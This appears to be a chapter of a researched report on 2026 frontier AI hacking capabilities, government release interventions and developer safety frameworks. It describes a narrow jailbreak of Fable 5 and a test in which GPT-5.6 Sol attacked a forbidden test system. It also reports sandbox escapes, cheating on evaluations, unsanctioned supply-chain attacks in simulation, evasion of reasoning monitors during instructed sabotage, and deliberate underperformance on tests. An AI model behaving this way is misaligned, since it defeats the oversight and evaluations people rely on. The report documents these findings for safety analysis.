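Anthropic had a decent reason for withholding details in April, when maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws. As a partial solution, it published a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. When a report comes out, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that Anthropic didn't change the report. A match proves that the company had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious or that another model couldn't have found it.

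Independent evidence supports part of Anthropic's claim. The AI Security Institute measured a clear improvement in carrying out whole attacks. The research group Epoch AI collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was "a major advance in exploit development", which it distinguishes from finding flaws. Anthropic wrote in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. So Schneier may be largely right about finding ordinary flaws, but the restriction could still make sense because of the model's ability to exploit flaws once they are found.

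### Who was left out

Most of the launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them against smaller competitors. Anthropic chose such companies because fixing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. In terms of expected harm, it chose partners by D, the damage a successful attack would do. That is a sensible way to distribute scarce access. The terms also limited partners to security work, so they couldn't use the model to get ahead in their other business.

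But a regional hospital can't rely on Microsoft and Cisco for all of its security. It has to install their patches, set up its network properly and maintain any software it wrote itself. Anthropic conceded in June that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 organisations in Glasswing were at most about one in a thousand of that number.

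Small open-source projects could apply for access through a separate programme, and they received Anthropic's reports whether or not they had access. Many of them lacked the time to deal with the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the free scanning service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and that brand-new projects don't typically qualify. This avoids sending volunteers more reports than they can handle, but it leaves out the projects that most need help. The $4 million in donations was small next to the $100 million in credits for a model that mainly created more work for maintainers. But Anthropic began to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and many partners now use the model to write patches.

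Access also depended on where an organisation was. Anthropic presented the model's abilities as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep their lead in AI. The June group covered more than 15 countries, and the company said it intended to expand access much further, working with the US and allied governments. Until then, a bank or power company elsewhere had to wait for its suppliers' patches, while firms in the covered countries could find flaws in the same software. An American company was deciding which defenders got access first, and no public body could hear an appeal.

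### Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for vetted users

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Later that month it relaxed the restriction, releasing Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted users. Anthropic had set no figure in April for how reliable the safeguards had to be, so the release alone couldn't show whether they met the standard it had in mind.

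The split follows the plan in the Mythos Preview system card. In models on general sale, Anthropic intended to block uses that are almost always harmful and, in many or most cases, exploit development. Ordinary programmers could still look for flaws in their own code, and professionals who needed more access could apply for it. Anthropic had used the same trusted-access arrangement for biology, but it is harder to run for hacking because far more people have a legitimate reason to apply. Mistakes in deciding who gets access may help an attacker or keep a defender from repairing a real flaw.

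Soon after the new arrangement began, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models. By autumn Anthropic was widening access again, and on 6 October it merged Glasswing with its programme for security professionals, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Security teams now apply for one of three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which was better at finding flaws and, in controlled tests, less likely to escape its sandbox, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

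## The US government's interventions of June 2026: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US government intervened twice in the release of frontier models. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting both off for everyone. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

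### The executive order of 2 June

On its first day in office, the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era requirement for developers to submit safety tests to the government, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). White House officials then argued for weeks about how strict an executive order should be. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an early draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Trump put off signing it, telling CBS News and other outlets that he didn't want to endanger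 America's lead over China.

The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up testing for hacking ability only. It gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring this ability and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold and so become "covered frontier models".

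The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners jointly with the government. General release would come after the release to partners. In effect, Trump's order adds a government review before the kind of staged release that Anthropic had improvised for Mythos Preview.

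The last clause of this section rules out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A commentary on the legal site Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing or new statute.

Classifying the tests makes sense because developers can't train a model for questions they haven't seen, and attackers can't study the tests for ideas. But it also means that a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats companies alike.

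The order also addresses the shortage of help for defenders. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the findings and get patches distributed. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had mostly left out such organisations.

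The agencies finished the framework in early August. On 4 August White House staff went through it with invited companies, and the administration then declined to publish it. Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people at those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, a developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several offices take part, and no single agency is in charge.

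Open models are exempt, which is hard to justify by risk alone, since developers can't withdraw published weights.

A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House hadn't let companies scan or photograph the final document, which contains no process for publicly reporting incidents a model causes before release. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. According to The Next Web, the White House has also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate cyberdefence with AI.

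### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of these arrangements existed on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, has fewer safeguards. Before launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned that narrower jailbreaks would exist and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

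Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower one. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power and belongs to Glasswing. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It called the flaws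 minor and already known. This first statement didn't mention the exploit code, but Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June did. Exploit code, even for a simple flaw, sounds closer to what Sacks described.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the main passage. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before it could transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

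A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. That included people in the United States on work visas and some of Anthropic's employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company turned both models off for all customers that evening. Its less capable models stayed available.

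It is hard to see why the letter covered Mythos 5. The reported jailbreak got around Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had few safeguards and was protected mainly by Anthropic's choice of users. Restricting it took the most useful tool away from the defenders Anthropic had vetted, including Americans. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

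Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Over the next two weeks, the company repeated the Amazon researchers' examples on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the marginal risk of this jailbreak was close to zero.

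This doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe. Officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else a user could get the model to produce. But a technique that produces only what weaker models produce freely is poor evidence that a universal jailbreak will soon be found, and the experts who had looked for one hadn't found one.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging with Fable 5. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the change may have done little to keep this information from users, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped it.

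The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, tried both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement supports the decision to restore Fable 5, but it also makes the original order harder to defend, because the old safeguards were already in place on 12 June.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 under the original ban. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.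 Anthropic was then still working with the government on when its other Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited a commitment to work with the government on release standards as one sign of progress. Neither side has said whether he would have lifted the controls without that commitment.

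The dispute arose partly because developers and officials had no shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on how far it goes beyond existing tools and probably low on how many kinds of attack it helps with.

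### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations that treat information as something a company can export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law can count this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Dutch officials used a similar idea in 2012, when they required an export licence for a bird flu manuscript.

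Exporters normally check a published control list to see whether their product needs a licence. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that new regulations usually need. BIS had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the tool was familiar but the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

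To apply these rules to Fable 5, the department had to show that the model was something it could control, that an "is informed" letter could cover all foreigners, and that letting somebody use the model counted as exporting it. Lawyers questioned the last two points in particular.

Lutnick cited a regulation on "military-intelligence" uses and users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to every foreign person in the world. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd and notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lutnick also cited a part of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him 12 questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).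 They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the act requires before identifying an emerging technology.

The question of what Anthropic exported is harder. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three answers.

The weights are the simplest case because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would cover Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them but not ordinary users. It might also block access for some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards.

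The model's answers might also count as technology under the regulations, which define it as information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items. Instructions for a cyberweapon could meet that definition, but most requests to a model have nothing to do with weapons. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, a claim Anthropic disputed. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter names the models but doesn't mention their answers.

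The remaining question is whether export rules cover access to the running model. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules, and in 2016 it said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release of it. A user in London who queries Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, architecture or code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

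The department could reply that access lets people copy a model indirectly through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing readable source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do this with a lot of effort, yet the deemed export rules exclude that version. The distillation argument also doesn't fit the facts very well. By all accounts the government acted because of a jailbreak that helped with hacking, and blocking that jailbreak did nothing to prevent distillation.

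Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". They differ partly in emphasis, since both analyses find the government's position much stronger for model weights than for everyday use. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the model and its answers are informational materials, which some US sanctions law protects. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

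In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the export control list for the first time. The weight controls applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation", and promised a replacement.

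Unlike Lutnick's letter, the Biden rule was public, applied to all companies, and let a developer calculate in advance whether its model was covered. But it used computing power as a stand-in for danger, so it couldn't distinguish a model that was good at hacking from one that wasn't. It also addressed a different risk. Controls on weights are meant to stop a foreign government or company from getting its own copy of a model, which it could then run without safeguards. They would not have prevented a jailbreak of a hosted model. If the rule had survived, the department would have had clearer authority over where Anthropic sent Fable 5's weights, but still no clear authority over who could use the hosted model.

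### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before the order against Anthropic. On Wednesday 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The request came from two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Altman also spoke that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

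A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) supports the comparison, reporting that Sol, the largest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of building exploits while producing only about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged Sol to be below the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. As with Mythos Preview in April, the developer's own safety framework didn't require the restriction.

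The preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at 20. OpenAI sent the government names, and officials responded. The Information reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI told the public that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Only Altman's wording implies that officials could veto a customer. Roytburg and Nolan likewise report that customers needed government clearance.

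OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, cyberdefenders and partners abroad. It agreed to a short preview because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. Fable 5 was still switched off, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to think so.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On the night of 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three versions would go on general sale, and it released them on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and he called their technical abilities impressive.

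Axios reported in another *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. That accurately describes the executive order. But Altman had told his staff that the government was approving customers one at a time, and OpenAI had just watched Lutnick shut down its main competitor's best product.

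OpenAI's case also suggests that reviewing a model before release does less harm than reviewing it afterwards. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a product they had never used. Anthropic's customers had three days to start relying on Fable 5, then lost it without warning for almost three weeks.

### Speed against due process

The government could at least act fast. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours. If the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak, everyone with access to Fable 5 could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners, and waiting months for a formal rule would have been reckless. Mistakes were also fairly easy to reverse, because Anthropic held the weights and could turn the models back on. Officials may also have known things they couldn't publish, for example about foreign hackers.

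Anthropic had itself made a case for control when it described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release. Only two months later, it sold a version of the same class of model to the public. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it.

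These points justify having an emergency power, but not using it without ever giving reasons. Officials could have briefed Congress in private even if the evidence was secret, and the four House members who wrote to Lutnick offered to hold a classified meeting. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told another House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI did this kind of assessment, and that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter because the law didn't require them to. He wouldn't say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, as *The Wall Street Journal* had reported.

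The lack of a standard matters even more than the lack of published evidence, because it affects every developer. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, nobody can release a frontier model, since every safeguard in use has such jailbreaks. The government evidently didn't apply that standard to GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws and stayed on sale. Developers couldn't read whatever standard it did apply, so they couldn't design their safeguards to meet it.

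Unexplained decisions also invite suspicion about motives. The administration was already in court with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence against pure retaliation, since similar abilities led the government to restrict a company it was on good terms with. But OpenAI got a request and two weeks of cooperation, while Anthropic got an order with penalties attached. This may be partly because Anthropic had already released its model and, according to Sacks, had first turned down a request. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference this explains without seeing the evidence.

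The only way to challenge the government's decisions was to sue. A customer whom officials left off the GPT-5.6 list had no criteria to meet and nobody to ask for a second opinion. Even the voluntary review of cryptography papers around 1980 let authors who disagreed with the NSA appeal to a committee, and they could ignore its advice.

Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the August framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had said much the same of the executive order in June. Kessler's testimony supports them. Asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that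 companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process. A developer can legally skip the review, but it then risks a letter like Lutnick's, and courts might take months to decide whether that letter is legal.

Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and automated AI research. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 12 June the company repeated that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent,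 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position suits Anthropic, which would be less likely to be singled out if the same rules bound its competitors, but it is still the right answer to what went wrong in June. If the law had required officials to show how much a jailbreak adds to what other models already offer, the Amazon report would probably have led to a new classifier, and Fable 5 could have stayed on sale while Anthropic built it.

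## GPT-6 Astra and the first Critical rating

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI acted on a hacking threshold that it had published more than a year earlier. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and when it put the model on general sale, it reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for vetted users. By contrast, Anthropic's framework had no hacking threshold when the company restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol because the government asked it to.

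### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger if it can describe a plausible route to such harm and measure how close models are to causing it. The harm must also be one that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda, one of OpenAI's main worries about GPT-2, doesn't meet these criteria, and OpenAI now handles it through its usage policies.

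Three fields do qualify, each with two thresholds.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking | Finds and exploits unknown flaws, or invents and carries out whole attacks, without human help |
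| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High needs stronger security against theft and, if the rating is for biology or hacking, safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical rating covers dangers with no ready precedent and requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided what those safeguards should be, and it was supposed to "halt further development" of any model that reached Critical until it had.

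A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. It meets the first if, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many hardened (well-protected) real-world critical systems. It meets the second if it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". Neither criterion includes a number, so somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target hardened.

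OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI may ask outsiders for tests and opinions but, like Anthropic, gives them no veto.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the same "cannot rule out" rule in 2025 when releasing models with possible biological risks. This time the rule also restricted OpenAI's own staff, and the company paused internal work with Astra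 that didn't meet new security requirements. It also had monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, and alert security staff to risky actions.

OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another organisation's systems during a hacking test, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. The company could therefore no longer assume that a model was harmless before release.

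After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it receives. According to OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the pause to strengthen its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs then continued under stricter controls, while the largest stayed on hold until 28 August.

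On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI therefore stopped short of the complete halt described in the 2025 framework. It could argue that the halt applied only once it had found a model Critical, and that by then it had safeguards it considered adequate. But it restarted its largest training run four days before announcing that finding. The September announcement also describes only in general terms what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI had met a standard or was still developing one.

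### Evidence beyond a perfect benchmark score

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI also worried that Astra might remember some of the flaws from its training data. Models can also cheat on such tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a July 2026 summary of its work that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

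OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. It labelled the set June–August 2026. Astra built working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But 20 flaws in one program are a narrow sample, and exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

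During this test, Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. The benchmark didn't require finding new flaws, so the score alone would not have shown the result that mattered most for the Critical threshold.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it gained complete control from an ordinary user account. A working attack is better evidence than a benchmark score because somebody can check it by running it.

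These results come close to meeting the first part of the threshold, but the threshold refers to "many" systems, and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system. It also doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. Because so many people use browsers and operating systems, treating the threshold as met was the sensible choice, even if two examples don't strictly prove it.

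An outside company, Irregular, also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol. The scores were 30% and 15% on medium challenges, and 39% and 17% on hard ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, Elite. On a separate test of complete attacks, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

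Irregular's results confirm a large improvement, but Astra still failed often. A model can meet the Critical threshold without breaking into every target, because an attacker may need only one success.

### Safeguards against malicious users

The Critical rating describes what a model can do without safeguards. The framework allows OpenAI to release such a model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, the safeguards had to stop people from using the model to attack others and stop the model from launching attacks on its own.

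OpenAI uses several layers of protection against misuse. Astra is trained to refuse harmful requests, separate classifiers check for any it doesn't refuse, and other systems look for abuse afterwards. If an account seems risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests, and the monitoring takes more of the user's activity into account.

On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share it failed to refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold improvement. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would work is

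1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. But real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones, although an attacker can also learn from each refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test based on much the same reasoning. An automated attacker adjusts its approach over a conversation, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

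The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that protect the deployed product, so the product should be harder to jailbreak than the model alone. But the comparison with Sol may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed test sets to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

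The announcement doesn't estimate how often a skilled attacker would get past all the layers together, which is the figure most relevant to the release decision. OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it published the announcement, two days before launch. It promised to investigate new jailbreaks around the clock.

### Safeguards against the model itself

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra would stay within its instructions came from a test the company designed after the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model extremely difficult hacking puzzles and hid an easier way to get an answer in the surrounding test system, where the model was not allowed to look. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol seriously attacked the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the puzzles legitimately.

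Other tests gave less reassuring results. In simulated office work, Astra tried to get around barriers, such as denied access to a file, in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. On 9 September, six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these tests' limits and cautioned that a model with no failures on a test may still break rules in other settings.

In a summary dated 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had behaved better than Sol. Both findings can be true because the tests put the model in different situations, but a developer with only its own results would have judged the model too favourably.

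OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, and can stop it automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computing power. It also concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because Astra is less likely to mention incriminating things in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. When researchers asked the models to reason in a particular style, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains and Sol in 16.1%. A model with this much control over its written reasoning might also be able to hide a plan from a monitor.

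So far this is mostly a problem when researchers tell the model to evade monitoring. In one test they told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's systems secretly, and it sometimes evaded monitors that read only its reasoning. A specialised monitor that could also see the model's actions caught almost every attempt, but it was more prone to false alarms than the system OpenAI uses. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is trustworthy, but it didn't publish the limit.

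Astra could also deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. This matters little for Astra's hacking rating, which is already the highest OpenAI gives, but if a later model scored just below a threshold, the company would have to decide whether the score was genuine. The framework requires OpenAI either to find a test that overcomes such underperformance or to assume the model is more capable than it appears.

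### Daybreak and the cost to legitimate users

Everyone could use Astra from 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version handled defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked exploit development. A small group of alpha testers got the advanced hacking abilities first, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity.

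Astra's release was much wider than Mythos Preview's in April. A programmer could use Astra for ordinary work on the day it came out. But a security specialist who needed a working exploit to prove that a flaw was serious had to wait for approval, and the flaw stayed unfixed in the meantime.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, might be able to review a paused action and let the model continue. If a company had built Astra into its own software, the task would stop. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

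On launch day, OpenAI also announced a $1 billion programme called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* lists local governments, electricity grid operators, non-profits and open-source maintainers among the other intended users. The programme was to give users model access, credits, training and technical support over six months, starting in the United States and later in partner countries.

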